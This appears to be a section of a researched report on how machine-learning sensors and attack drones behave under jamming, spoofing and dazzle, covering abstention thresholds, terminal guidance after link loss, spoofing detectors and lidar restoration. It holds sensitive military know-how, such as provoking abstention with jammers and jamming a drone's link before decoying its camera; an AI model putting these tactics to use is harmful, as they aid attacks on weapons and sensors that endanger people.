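These figures are for the best of six networks in each test. Even so, in three of the six tests the network tended to assign higher confidence to ships of the type missing from its training data than to ships of the types it was trained on. Distance was the best method overall, but it failed when the missing type closely resembled one in the training data.

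Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, found a different problem in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained networks to recognise vehicles from simulated radar images with heavy added noise. They flagged any image whose nearest training example was unusually far away, using a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images. The table gives the range for four networks.

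| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Vehicles identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same added noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | None to identify |
| Pure noise | 100% | None to identify |

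The method flagged all the pure noise, which suggests it may be able to detect heavy jamming. But it also flagged many good images, including most of the simulated ones that were cleaner than the training data. For the most accurate network, it flagged 432 of the 1,345 real images taken at a similar angle. Rejecting them would have prevented 96 of the network's 172 errors but also discarded 336 correct answers. Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not a good substitute for measuring whether the network still works.

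### When the enemy provokes abstention

A system can use any of these scores to abstain, which means giving no answer, asking a person or switching to another sensor. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a correct strike is worth *V* and a wrong one costs *C*, striking is better than abstaining only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

p > C ÷ (V + C)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the weapon should strike only when the network's confidence score is above 0.9. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the network is right. If jamming leaves the scores at 0.95 but only 15% of the answers are right, the weapon strikes when it should not.

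Lehmann and colleagues tested a simpler rule, discarding the 10% of each network's answers that had the lowest confidence. On clean images this raised the accuracy of the rest. As the cloud and noise became heavier, the errors were no longer concentrated among the uncertain answers, so the gain shrank to zero and, for a few networks, turned slightly negative. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) offers a possible reason. In its tests, calibration error rose with the corruption for right and wrong answers separately, which means the networks became less confident when they were right and more confident when they were wrong. Those networks kept adjusting to the images they received, which may have strengthened the effect.

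A better abstention rule creates another weakness, because an enemy can deliberately cause the system to abstain. Designers usually set the threshold so that abstention is rare in ordinary conditions, but jamming changes those conditions. If a weapon does not strike when its image is noisy, an enemy can protect a target by placing a jammer or smoke screen beside it. The enemy does not need to know how the network works or make it misidentify the target. A detector that flags all pure noise is especially easy to trigger, and raising *T* lowers the scores further, so weaker jamming can push them below the threshold.

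The same tactic can overload human analysts. Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 objects an hour and sends analysts the 2% it classifies with low confidence, which is 200 images an hour. If jamming raises the share to 40%, they have 4,000 to check, and real targets may wait in the queue for hours.

Abstaining is still often better than making a confident error, because it is visible and the enemy has to keep transmitting to cause it. An attack drone over a town usually does less harm by missing an opportunity than by striking the wrong building, but an air-defence system that abstains may let a missile through. The designer can reduce the loss by giving the system a fallback, such as a sensor that the same jammer cannot affect. Lowering the threshold during jamming would bring back the confident errors it was meant to prevent.

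A committee advising the US Air Force wrote in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that AI models "do not know what they do not know". It recommended testing attacks on a system's availability as well as its accuracy, and using separate monitors to check performance during operation. An attacker who makes a model decline to answer is attacking its availability, so a test that counts only wrong answers would miss the attack.

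### Detectors that report nothing

Much of the evidence on overconfidence comes from classifiers, which receive one image and must assign it a label. Many military systems must first find the target with a detector, which proposes boxes around possible objects, scores each one and discards those below a threshold, so it can return none. When noise or dazzle hides a vehicle, every box on it may fall below the threshold, and the detector then misses the vehicle instead of confidently mislabelling it. A radar's CFAR stage can also drop a target before any network receives the data.

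Detectors can mistake an unfamiliar object for a known one or miss it completely. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, cites earlier work in which most detectors were too confident when they mistook an unknown object for a known one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports that detectors may also ignore unknown objects, and that two standard measures of how well detectors recognize unfamiliar input do not reveal this because they cover only the boxes the detector drew.

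A detector can also fail silently by reporting no objects. It gives confidence scores only to objects it reports, so a jammed view of a tank and a clear view of an empty field may produce the same empty list, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The system could distinguish the two by checking the image itself for noise and saturation, or by checking whether a vehicle it was tracking has vanished from open ground.

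## What changes when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator?

Most small attack drones depend on radio links to a pilot, so an enemy can stop many of them by jamming those links. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack on a target that the pilot marked before the link failed. Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers say it makes strikes several times more likely to succeed, but nobody has published a controlled comparison. Once the link is gone, the pilot can no longer cancel the attack or see whether the drone is heading for the wrong object.

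### Control, video and data links

First-person-view (FPV) drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies using video goggles. A control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and a video link carries the camera's picture back. Some drones also have a data link that reports their condition or exchanges information with other drones.

Jamming acts on receivers, so the control and video links are jammed in different places. In RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"*, Maksym Teftul of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries explains that the control receiver is on the drone and the video receiver is with the pilot. Jamming either one is enough to disable the drone.

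Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and both transmit with 1 watt. A 50-watt jammer beside the target is 1 kilometre from the drone. If the antennas are similar and all the jamming falls within the link's band, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the drone is

J/S = (50 ÷ 1) × (10 ÷ 1)² = 5,000, or 37 dB

The same jammer is about as far from the pilot as the drone is, so distance gives it no advantage against the video link. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the pilot's receiver is only 50, or 17 dB.

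Jamming often disrupts a drone's video link more easily than its control link. Schwennesen's *Eyewitness to war* describes a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, where engineers said their control links had held up well. Those links hop between frequencies, switch channels automatically and can use several receivers. Analogue video occupies a wide band at fairly high power, which makes it easy to find and jam. The pilot then sees only "snow". Digital video resists jamming better, but its delay is about 100 milliseconds, compared with 20 for analogue. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone flies 2.8 metres during the digital delay and 0.6 metres during the analogue one.

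*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives rare figures from a team whose drones lacked terminal guidance. Jajcay served as a volunteer in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. Of the team's sorties, 43% hit the intended target and exploded, while enemy jamming brought down 31%. Ukrainian jamming caused another 3% to fail, and interference from other drones at least 3%. The success rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. The link also tended to fail near the ground, where hills and buildings blocked the signal.

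### What a drone can do without its link

The drone's software determines what happens next.

| Response | What the drone needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Nothing | The drone is lost |
| Hover or land | Automatic stabilisation | The jamming may outlast the battery |
| Return to base | A position or heading | Jamming or spoofing may also affect satellite navigation |
| Hold its course | Automatic control of height, speed and direction | The drone may hit an obstacle |
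| Follow a stored route | A way to find its position | The target may have moved |
| Pursue a marked target | A camera and a tracker | The tracker may switch to another object |

The cheapest drones have few options when they lose their link. Jajcay's drones had no satellite receiver, compass or inertial navigation, and could not really hover. A drone that returns by satellite navigation may then be vulnerable to spoofing. An Iranian engineer said Iran captured the RQ-170 this way, but that account remains unverified.

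CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, keeps a drone on course through jamming. When the signal deteriorates, the pilot levels the drone and switches on a "cruise control" that holds its height, speed and direction. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone flying at 25 metres per second could cross the largest zone in 24 seconds. The pilot can then take back control. Long-range drones can instead follow a stored route, in some cases by matching camera images with a map.

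### How terminal guidance works

The pilot first flies the drone towards the target as usual. The pilot then uses an enlarged part of the picture to identify the target and place a marker on it, and flips a switch. From then on, a tracker on the drone finds the marked object in each new camera frame, and the flight controller steers towards it. In the module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, a separate neural network keeps refining the outline of the target. CSIS puts that module's cost at about $50 to $100.

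Not every such system uses machine learning. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) explains that basic trackers follow a patch of contrast and need no training, while advanced ones use trained networks to distinguish types of object. Because a contrast tracker cannot identify objects, it may follow whatever looks most like the marked patch. A trained recogniser can also check that the object still belongs to the right class.

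The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse near the Russian border. Jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. The third was a Bumblebee, from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot marked the building and released control. The drone lost its link on the way down but continued and exploded against an outer wall. Another drone filmed the impact, though it was unclear whether the attack had harmed anyone.

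The pilot has to mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area. If the jammer covers 300 metres and the tracker can lock on from 500 metres, a drone flying at 25 metres per second gives the pilot 8 seconds to mark the target. According to The New York Times, Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, could lock on from 400 metres at first and from 2,000 metres by summer 2025. At 2,000 metres, the pilot in this example would have 68 seconds.

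But a distant target is harder to recognise. If a camera spreads a 90-degree view over 720 pixels, a vehicle 6 metres long is about 4 pixels wide at 500 metres and 1 pixel wide at 2,000 metres. Enlarging the picture adds no detail, so locking on to a target at long range requires a higher-resolution camera or a narrower view.

### Does success really rise from 10–20% to 70–80%?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, though some of them sell the technology. The figures are estimates, and the report does not compare similar missions with and without the software, so differences in the pilots, targets, weather or strength of the jamming could account for part of the gain.

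How much the software helps depends on the pilot's success rate without it. CSIS also reports that most FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. If those pilots also reached 70–80% with the software, their success rate would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high, a smaller gain than the three- to fourfold increase CSIS gives for drone strikes in general. "Success" may also mean different things in these figures, because the software usually hits a tank somewhere but not necessarily at a weak point.

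Jajcay's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain could come from defeating enemy jamming. If terminal guidance had saved every drone that enemy jamming brought down, and those drones had then hit as often as the rest, the team's success rate would have risen from 43% to 62%. To reach 70–80%, the software would also have to prevent other failures, such as pilots' mistakes and links lost behind buildings. It can plausibly prevent some of both, but not failures caused by faulty warheads.

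Manufacturers' figures are weaker evidence. The Fourth Law claims that its module makes missions two to five times as successful, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). The Bumblebee's direct-hit rate of over 70% comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit. A system with a true success rate of 75% would hit ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten hits do not establish a rate near 100%.

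In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War was much more sceptical, finding that neither side had yet used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of tests, called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on frontline drones. The drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Terminal guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones, but pilots struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a target to use it.

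That difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. If only half the drones get close enough to lock on, and 75% of those hit, then 38% of all launched drones hit. An interviewee who counts only the drones that got close enough would report 75%.

### How many drones have it?

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. By the end of 2025, NORDA had delivered more than 50,000 Underdog modules to frontline units. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* puts the country's 2025 FPV drone production at 3 million, so the modules equal about 1.7% of that output. Other companies also make modules, so the total share was higher, but The New York Times still found drones under full human control far more common. Technicians told the newspaper that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle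 and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance became widespread on FPV drones in 2025 and on larger fixed-wing drones in 2026, and that it has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described. The fixed-wing drones began attacking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in spring 2026.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that drones trailing a fibre-optic cable make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This casts doubt on the claim that terminal guidance has "largely solved" the problem of jamming, because the Guard would have had less reason to switch if terminal guidance had made radio drones reliable under jamming. However, the Guard is only one force, and Ukraine as a whole relies much less on cable than Russia does, according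 to the Kyiv Independent. The 2026 evidence supports wide and growing use of terminal guidance, but there is still no public success rate based on a known number of launches.

### Keeping the link by cable, new frequencies or relays

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries commands and video as light, so a radio jammer cannot affect them. The drone also emits no radio signal for an enemy to detect. Kostiuk and colleagues give a usual range of 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian models, with some reports of 50 or 65. The cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. It can snag on obstacles, and may tangle if the drone circles or doubles back. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

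Radio links can also be made more resistant to jamming. In the earlier example, J/S at the drone was 37 dB. Sending commands from a relay drone 1 kilometre away, instead of from a pilot 10 kilometres away, would make the command signal 100 times stronger and lower J/S to 17 dB. Hopping across a band 50 times as wide as the signal would lower J/S by another 17 dB, to 0 dB, the same reduction as for a radar that changes frequency. Ukrainian engineers have also moved video to unusual frequencies, including a band full of satellite traffic. However, an enemy can detect a relay, and jamming follows links to their new frequencies.

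Some drones connect through mobile-phone networks or satellites instead, and the network's owner can cut these links without jamming. In January 2026 Russia was fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers, which extended their range. SpaceX, which owns Starlink, blocked Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that this was already weakening Russia's attacks on supply lines.

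### Does jamming lead to weapons that choose their own targets?

RNT Foundation's *More GNSS Jamming = More AI controlled weapons faster* (2026), a social-media post that the navigation advocacy group republished, argues that successful jamming speeds up the development of weapons with no human in control. The history of terminal guidance supports part of this claim. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA, told The New York Times that the search for a solution began because pilots' success rates were falling, and jamming was among the main causes of the decline.

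With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target. The pressure to automate that choice comes from jamming that breaks the link before the pilot has seen a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in summer 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line rather than near targets, which made it hard to stay connected to drones after launch. A drone that loses its link this early can abort its mission, attack stored coordinates or search for a target itself.

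Some drones can now select targets themselves, according to official and press accounts. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that reportedly detects and selects targets and needs no operator to approve the strike. Euromaidan Press reported that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, software on the country's longer-range drones recognises military equipment in the target area and marks it for attack. The ministry says the software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but the report gives no error rate.

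Jamming has also led to fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control until impact. Armies also have reasons to automate besides jamming. CSIS found that Ukraine's main aim was to remove soldiers from direct combat, because Russia has more soldiers. Software also shortens training to as little as 30 minutes and works where hills block the radio signal. Automation would probably have advanced without jamming, though more slowly.

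Many of the people involved also resist letting software choose targets. RBC-Ukraine's article on jamming says AI cannot be trusted with that choice because it might hit a civilian or a civilian vehicle. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports similar unease on both sides about false positives and friendly fire. The technology has also been a limit. In October 2025 the founder of The Fourth Law said full autonomy was feasible in single demonstrations but mass deployment was "nowhere in sight".

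There is good evidence that jamming sped up the adoption of terminal guidance, but weaker evidence that it makes automatic target selection unavoidable. The pressure to automate is probably greatest for drones that fly too far to be controlled by cable. The ministry describes automatic recognition for Ukraine's longer-range drones, which attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front.

### What the pilot can no longer do

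While the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can make small corrections, such as steering towards thinner armour, and may also be able to abort the attack. In a NORDA test, the drone dived at a moving car, and the pilot took back control just before impact. Without a link, the drone would have hit the car.

A longer lock range makes this problem worse. At 25 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 400 metres is beyond recall for at most 16 seconds, but one that locks on from 2,000 metres may be beyond recall for 80 seconds. In that time, a civilian car could reach the target or soldiers could surrender.

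The pilot is also the person most likely to notice a mistake by the tracker. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. A pilot with a working link might have corrected it. Once the link is gone, the pilot can't check targets that the recogniser has identified with low confidence, and if the recogniser is wrong but reports high confidence, the drone continues to the wrong target. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the link first and then using smoke, a laser or a decoy against the camera.

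Partial jamming can cut the video but leave the control link working. The pilot could then still send a command to abort, but without a picture would not know whether to.

When the link is lost, the unit may also never learn what the drone hit, unless a second drone is watching, so failures can go uncounted. Success rates based only on recorded attacks may therefore be too high, because they leave out flights on which terminal guidance matters most. Developers also lose the images they would need to correct the recogniser.

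### Groups of drones that share data

Drones that work as a group need links to one another as well as to an operator. According to Euromaidan Press, software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets a group decide which drone attacks first and adapt if one fails, and Ukrainian forces had flown over a hundred missions with it. Units usually launch three to eight drones at a time. Kostiuk and colleagues list unreliable communications and overloaded networks among the reasons groups have stayed small. If every drone exchanged data directly with every other, three drones would need 3 links, eight would need 28 and fifty would need 1,225.

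A group of drones that loses its data links may still attack, but several drones may choose the same target and miss others. When the links work, one drone that mistakes a decoy for a tank can pass the error to the rest. Designers can reduce this risk by having each drone check the target with its own camera, although drones that use the same image-recognition model may all make the same mistake.

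Drones may be able to coordinate to some extent without radio. In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist observed six Russian drones flying together with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another by camera. Radio jamming cannot interrupt this visual recognition, but fog or darkness could.

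## Can machine learning detect interference or repair its effects?

Neural networks can detect most of the spoofed stretches in recorded drone flights, and one network has recovered most of the vehicles that a jammer hid from a lidar. Both results come from civilian equipment. Where spoofing is rare, however, most of a good detector's alarms are false, and a network that restores an image from a dazzled sensor may erase the target.

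### Detecting spoofing from a drone's movements

A spoofed drone steers to correct an error that does not exist, so it may move oddly even when the satellite signal looks normal. A team at East Texas A&M University looked for such movements without using GPS data. As Harrison (2026) reports in *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones*, the team used a public dataset of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. The attacks gave the drone either a single false position or false coordinates that changed over time. The team kept 22 whole flights for testing, so no test flight appeared in training.

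The researchers compared eight models. The best had already learned patterns from large general collections of measurements over time, and the team trained only a separate classifier to sort short stretches of flight into normal and abnormal. With ten consecutive readings, a model called Chronos scored 97.5% on a measure that balances the share of abnormal stretches it catches against the share of its alarms that are correct. Harrison, who works for the university, gives neither share separately. If the measure is the usual F-score, then

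F = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

For every 100 abnormal stretches it caught, Chronos therefore made about five errors, but the split between misses and false alarms is unknown. An earlier master's thesis from the same group, *Trajectory-Driven Intelligent System for UAV Location Integrity Checks* (Shin, 2025), reports classification performance of up to 98.9% with a false-alarm rate below 1%, again from movement alone.

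The 2026 test set is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate for whole flights. If ten of the 22 flights were normal, a detector could have raised no false alarms on them and still have a true rate as high as 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 normal flights without a false alarm. A low rate per stretch of flight can also produce a high rate per flight. If each flight has 60 stretches, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of normal flights will have at least one.

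The team ran its models on recordings and plans to run them during flight next. A detector that uses only movement data probably cannot react until the drone starts responding to the false position. A slow drift in that position would be the hardest to detect, because the drone's corrections would resemble those it makes in a light wind.

### Comparing the camera's view with a satellite image

*DeepSIM*, a system from 2020, detects GPS spoofing by comparing the view from a drone's camera with a stored satellite image of the position that GPS reports. A neural network judges whether the two show the same place. This is easier than finding the drone on a map, because the network has to check only one place. The researchers trained and tested several networks on 967 pairs of images, partly taken with real drones such as the DJI Phantom 4 Advanced. The best network detected spoofing with a success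 rate of about 95% in less than 100 milliseconds.

The false position has to be far enough from the true one for the two images to differ. If the camera sees 150 metres of ground and the spoofer shifts the position by 1 metre per second, as in the PX4 experiments, the two views still share 80% of their width after half a minute. Snow, darkness and rebuilt streets could cause false alarms, just as they cause errors in map matching. But the spoofer does not control what the camera sees, so even a perfect imitation of the satellite signals would not hide a large error.

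### Learned detectors and simpler statistical tests

One conventional way to add up small, persistent errors is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the differences *r* between measurements and predictions:

S = max(0, previous S + r − k)

It raises an alarm when the total, S, passes a limit. Suppose *k* is 0.25 metres, the limit is 5 metres and a spoofer causes a steady error of 0.5 metres. The total then grows by 0.25 metres per reading on average, and the alarm comes after about 20 readings. Without spoofing, the total keeps falling back towards zero.

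*Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) compared a learned detector with three conventional tests, including CUSUM, and three older learned methods. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave the older learned methods the same sequence of differences that their own detector used. Their detector did better on most measures across several noise levels and attack strengths, which they attribute to its ability to model errors that do not follow a normal distribution. This is reasonable evidence that learning can improve on conventional tests, but the researchers rebuilt the other methods themselves, and different thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

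Better conventional processing might narrow it too. *Accelerometer Aided GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Wavelet Based Time-Frequency Analysis* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, says that simple tests comparing satellite-derived acceleration with an accelerometer's readings have limited sensitivity. It instead uses wavelet analysis, which looks for short-lived changes at different frequencies and does not itself require a neural network.

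Some detectors combine the two approaches. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) addresses spoofing that shifts the reported position slowly to escape detection. A network trained by reinforcement learning steers the drone and estimates how much future reward each action will bring. A conventional statistical method calculates the probability that the pattern of these estimates has just changed. This needs no extra sensor, but a false position that barely altered the expected reward would be hard to detect.

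### How often is an alarm right?

The value of an alarm depends on how common spoofing is. Suppose a detector catches 99% of spoofed flights and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal ones. If an enemy spoofs one flight in a thousand, then in 100,000 flights the detector catches 99 of the 100 spoofed ones and raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 normal ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are correct.

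The table repeats the calculation for other shares of spoofed flights and for a weaker detector that catches 95% and raises false alarms on 5%.

| Flights spoofed | Alarms that are right, 99% detector | Alarms that are right, 95% detector | Spoofed flights among those without an alarm, 99% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% | 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 16% | 1 in 9,800 |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 68% | 1 in 890 |
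| 1 in 2 | 99% | 95% | 1 in 100 |

Spoofing is much more common near a front than in peacetime. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, reported that Lithuania had described how Russia steers Ukrainian drones into NATO members' territory. The share of flights affected is not public, but if it is near one in ten, most alarms from even the weaker detector are correct. However, the absence of an alarm becomes less reassuring as spoofing becomes more common.

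The error rates would probably change near a front as well. A drone that dodges gunfire or flies through jamming moves in ways not seen in peacetime test flights, which could raise the false-alarm rate. If half of all flights were spoofed, 91% of alarms would still be right even if that rate rose from 1% to 10%. An enemy who learned to evade the detector would do more damage than the extra false alarms. If the detector caught only half of the spoofed flights, about a third of the flights without an alarm would be spoofed.

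The harm from a false alarm depends on what the drone does next. If it discards a good satellite fix and continues on inertial navigation, it may miss its target. If it only starts comparing its camera image with a map, it uses some extra computing time. A designer can therefore accept many false alarms when the response does little harm.

### Recognising the type of radar jamming

Different types of radar jamming leave different patterns in the received signal, which a neural network can learn to recognise. For example, swept noise moves across the band in a sawtooth, and a jammer that repeatedly records and replays parts of a pulse leaves regular gaps in the spectrum.

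Digital copies can also contain small flaws. Calatrava and colleagues describe work on the flaws that appear when a jammer's memory stores a wave's phase in a limited number of steps. The rounding adds weak extra frequencies to the copy. The strongest of these has about 2% of the copy's power with eight steps and about 0.0015% with 256. Jammers that use more steps therefore leave less evidence for any detector, whether learned or conventional.

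The nine networks that Xing and colleagues attacked had learned to recognise six single types of jamming and four mixtures. Six of the networks classified all 1,000 test signals correctly. These scores are weak evidence of how the networks would handle unfamiliar jamming, because the test signals came from the same simulation as the rest of the data and had the same limits. For instance, dense false targets always came in groups of three to six. The networks would also give an eleventh type of jamming one of the ten labels, unless a separate check caught it.

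The added signal that made these networks wrong 67% of the time was an attack on the detector itself. Signals calculated on convolutional networks, which examine short sections at a time, had a 77% success rate in fooling networks that process the signal step by step, and 53% against transformers. Two methods borrowed from attacks on images fooled the networks 30% and 37% of the time on average. An unusual design therefore gives a radar some protection, but a recogniser that is wrong half the time under attack is a poor basis for choosing a countermeasure.

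### Rebuilding a jammed lidar scan

A lidar normally records the light returning from each direction but keeps only the strongest peak. Under jamming, that peak usually comes from the attacker's laser, but the real echo still reaches the sensor. If the attacker fires a 5-nanosecond pulse every 500 nanoseconds, the pulses cover only 1% of the time, so most real echoes arrive in the gaps.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* describes PULSAR-Net, a network from Keio University and Sony that works on the lidar's full recording, called the waveform. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once. Real echoes arrive at different times because each laser hits something different. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so its pulses reach every receiver at the same moment. The network labels each part of the waveform as background,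 real echo or attack. The software then removes the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak.

The researchers trained the network on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, to which they added simulated jamming. The table gives the share of points that each method placed within half a metre of the original when five lasers fired together.

| Method | nuScenes | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
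| No defence | 3% | 3% |
| Subtracting the average of the receivers | 38% | 30% |
| PULSAR-Net | 86% | 90% |

Because the attack is common to all the receivers, a simple defence is to subtract their average signal. This removed most of the attack pulses, but the rest still produced false points, and the subtraction weakened the real echoes. Subtraction still helped an object detector somewhat. In one KITTI test with 25 lasers firing together, the detector scored 41 out of 100 after subtraction and 56 after PULSAR-Net, compared with 75 without jamming. Two common filters that delete isolated points recovered no objects, because they work after the lidar has discarded the waveform.

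The team then jammed a real lidar that it had developed with a major manufacturer. A network trained only on simulated attacks recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar stood still, and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The team had no unjammed recordings of the driving scenes, so it is unclear how many of the missing vehicles the detector would have overlooked even without jamming.

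This is the best evidence here that a learned repair can work on a real sensor, but the network's performance depends on its training data. It recovered 82% of the points when trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, but only 59% when trained on KITTI and tested on nuScenes. It also needs a waveform that most lidars do not output. It processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end desktop graphics card, which a small drone could not easily carry. The researchers suggest running it only when a simpler detector reports jamming.

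### Restoring a dazzled image

A saturated camera has no equivalent of the discarded waveform, so researchers have changed the optics as well as the software. *Learning to See Through Dazzle*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology and the US Naval Research Laboratory, puts a transparent mask next to the lens. The mask protects the sensor by spreading the laser's light over many hundreds of pixels and lowering its peak intensity about a thousandfold, but it also blurs the scene. A network fills in the saturated area, a mathematical step reverses the known blur, and a second network refines the result.

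The researchers trained three versions on 10,000 images with simulated laser light at up to a million times the level that saturates an unprotected sensor. They compared these versions with eleven other restoration networks, first in simulation and then in a laboratory, where they photographed a single scene with and without a laser. The table gives the average squared error in brightness, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

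| Network | Simulation | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| SGAN-F, the team's most elaborate version | 0.0023 | 0.0085 |
| DeepRFT, an earlier network | 0.0028 | 0.0070 |
| SGAN-B, the team's basic version | 0.0041 | 0.0032 |

SGAN-F was the most accurate of the 14 networks in simulation and the second least accurate in the laboratory. Its restored pictures contained ghost patterns from the laser. The researchers think these came from reflections inside the lens, which their simulation had left out. One scene is too few to rank the networks reliably, but the reversal shows how a network's apparent advantage can disappear when its training data leaves out a form of interference.

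Peng, Gemar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through Flare*, added lens flare to the simulation and extended the method to lasers of any visible colour. They trained the mask and the restoration network together on 100,000 images, and report image quality 10.1% better than with the earlier mask. They tested the system only in simulation, so it is unknown whether adding flare solved the laboratory problem. Neither study measured whether a target recogniser works better on the restored images.

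### Recovered evidence and plausible guesses

PULSAR-Net mostly recovers information that is still in the sensor's recording. It can misclassify a leftover attack pulse as an echo, but every point it outputs corresponds to a peak in the recorded light. Removing the blur from a masked image also recovers existing information, because light from each part of the scene still reaches the sensor, spread over known positions. Some of the light from behind the laser spot may land on unsaturated pixels.

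When a network fills in saturated pixels, however, it can only use what was usual in similar training images. If a road with a tank on it and an empty road produce exactly the same recorded image, a network that uses only that image must give both the same restoration, and at least one restoration will be wrong no matter how much the network is trained.

Suppose the laser hides a stretch of road, and one in a thousand such stretches in the training images has a vehicle on it. A network trained to minimise its average error will fill the gap with empty road, even when a vehicle is there. The training in both dazzle studies rewards images that a second network classifies as real, so the invented part is likely to look convincing. A network trained mostly on military scenes could make the opposite mistake and add a vehicle.

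A plausible guess at the missing detail may be good enough for a holiday photograph, but in targeting it can hide the sensor's failure. Before a dazzled image is restored, software can count the saturated pixels, and a recogniser may give a low confidence score. After restoration, the saturation is gone and the recogniser may give a high score to an object that no sensor recorded. An enemy could exploit this by dazzling the camera just enough to cover a vehicle, so that the network fills in the area with road.

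A designer can reduce the danger by having the system record which pixels the network filled in and pass that record on with the image. The recogniser, or the person who approves the strike, can then treat those pixels as missing.

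## Are learned systems more exposed than the conventional processing they replace?

Small, calculated changes to the input can cause large errors in neural networks, a weakness that conventional signal processing mostly lacks. Getting such changes into a military sensor is hard, though, and a well-trained network can outperform older methods in noise and clutter. No published experiment appears to have tested both kinds of processor under the same jamming and counted how often each fails without warning.

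### The case for greater exposure

The engineer who writes a CFAR detector chooses its threshold and knows what kind of noise it assumes, whereas a neural network learns which features to respond to from its training examples. It learns whatever features separate those examples, so networks trained on MSTAR images learned to identify vehicles from the ground around them. An enemy who alters that ground exploits a rule that no engineer wrote and that a design review is unlikely to find.

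A network also depends heavily on its training data. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model that will be inaccurate in the cold because it was trained without data from freezing weather. Even an update to a sensor's software can change the data enough to cause errors. Jamming also changes the data, in ways the enemy chooses.

Every copy of a network makes the same mistakes. Suppose 100 drones carry the same network, and a new type of decoy has a 10% chance of fooling it. On average ten drones attack the decoy, the same as if each had an independent 10% chance of being fooled. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of losing more than 20 drones would be less than one in a thousand, but with identical networks there is about a 10% chance of losing nearly all of them. Copies of conventional software also share their faults, and Russian jamming made Excalibur shells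 miss as a group, so this is as much an argument against uniform equipment as against machine learning.

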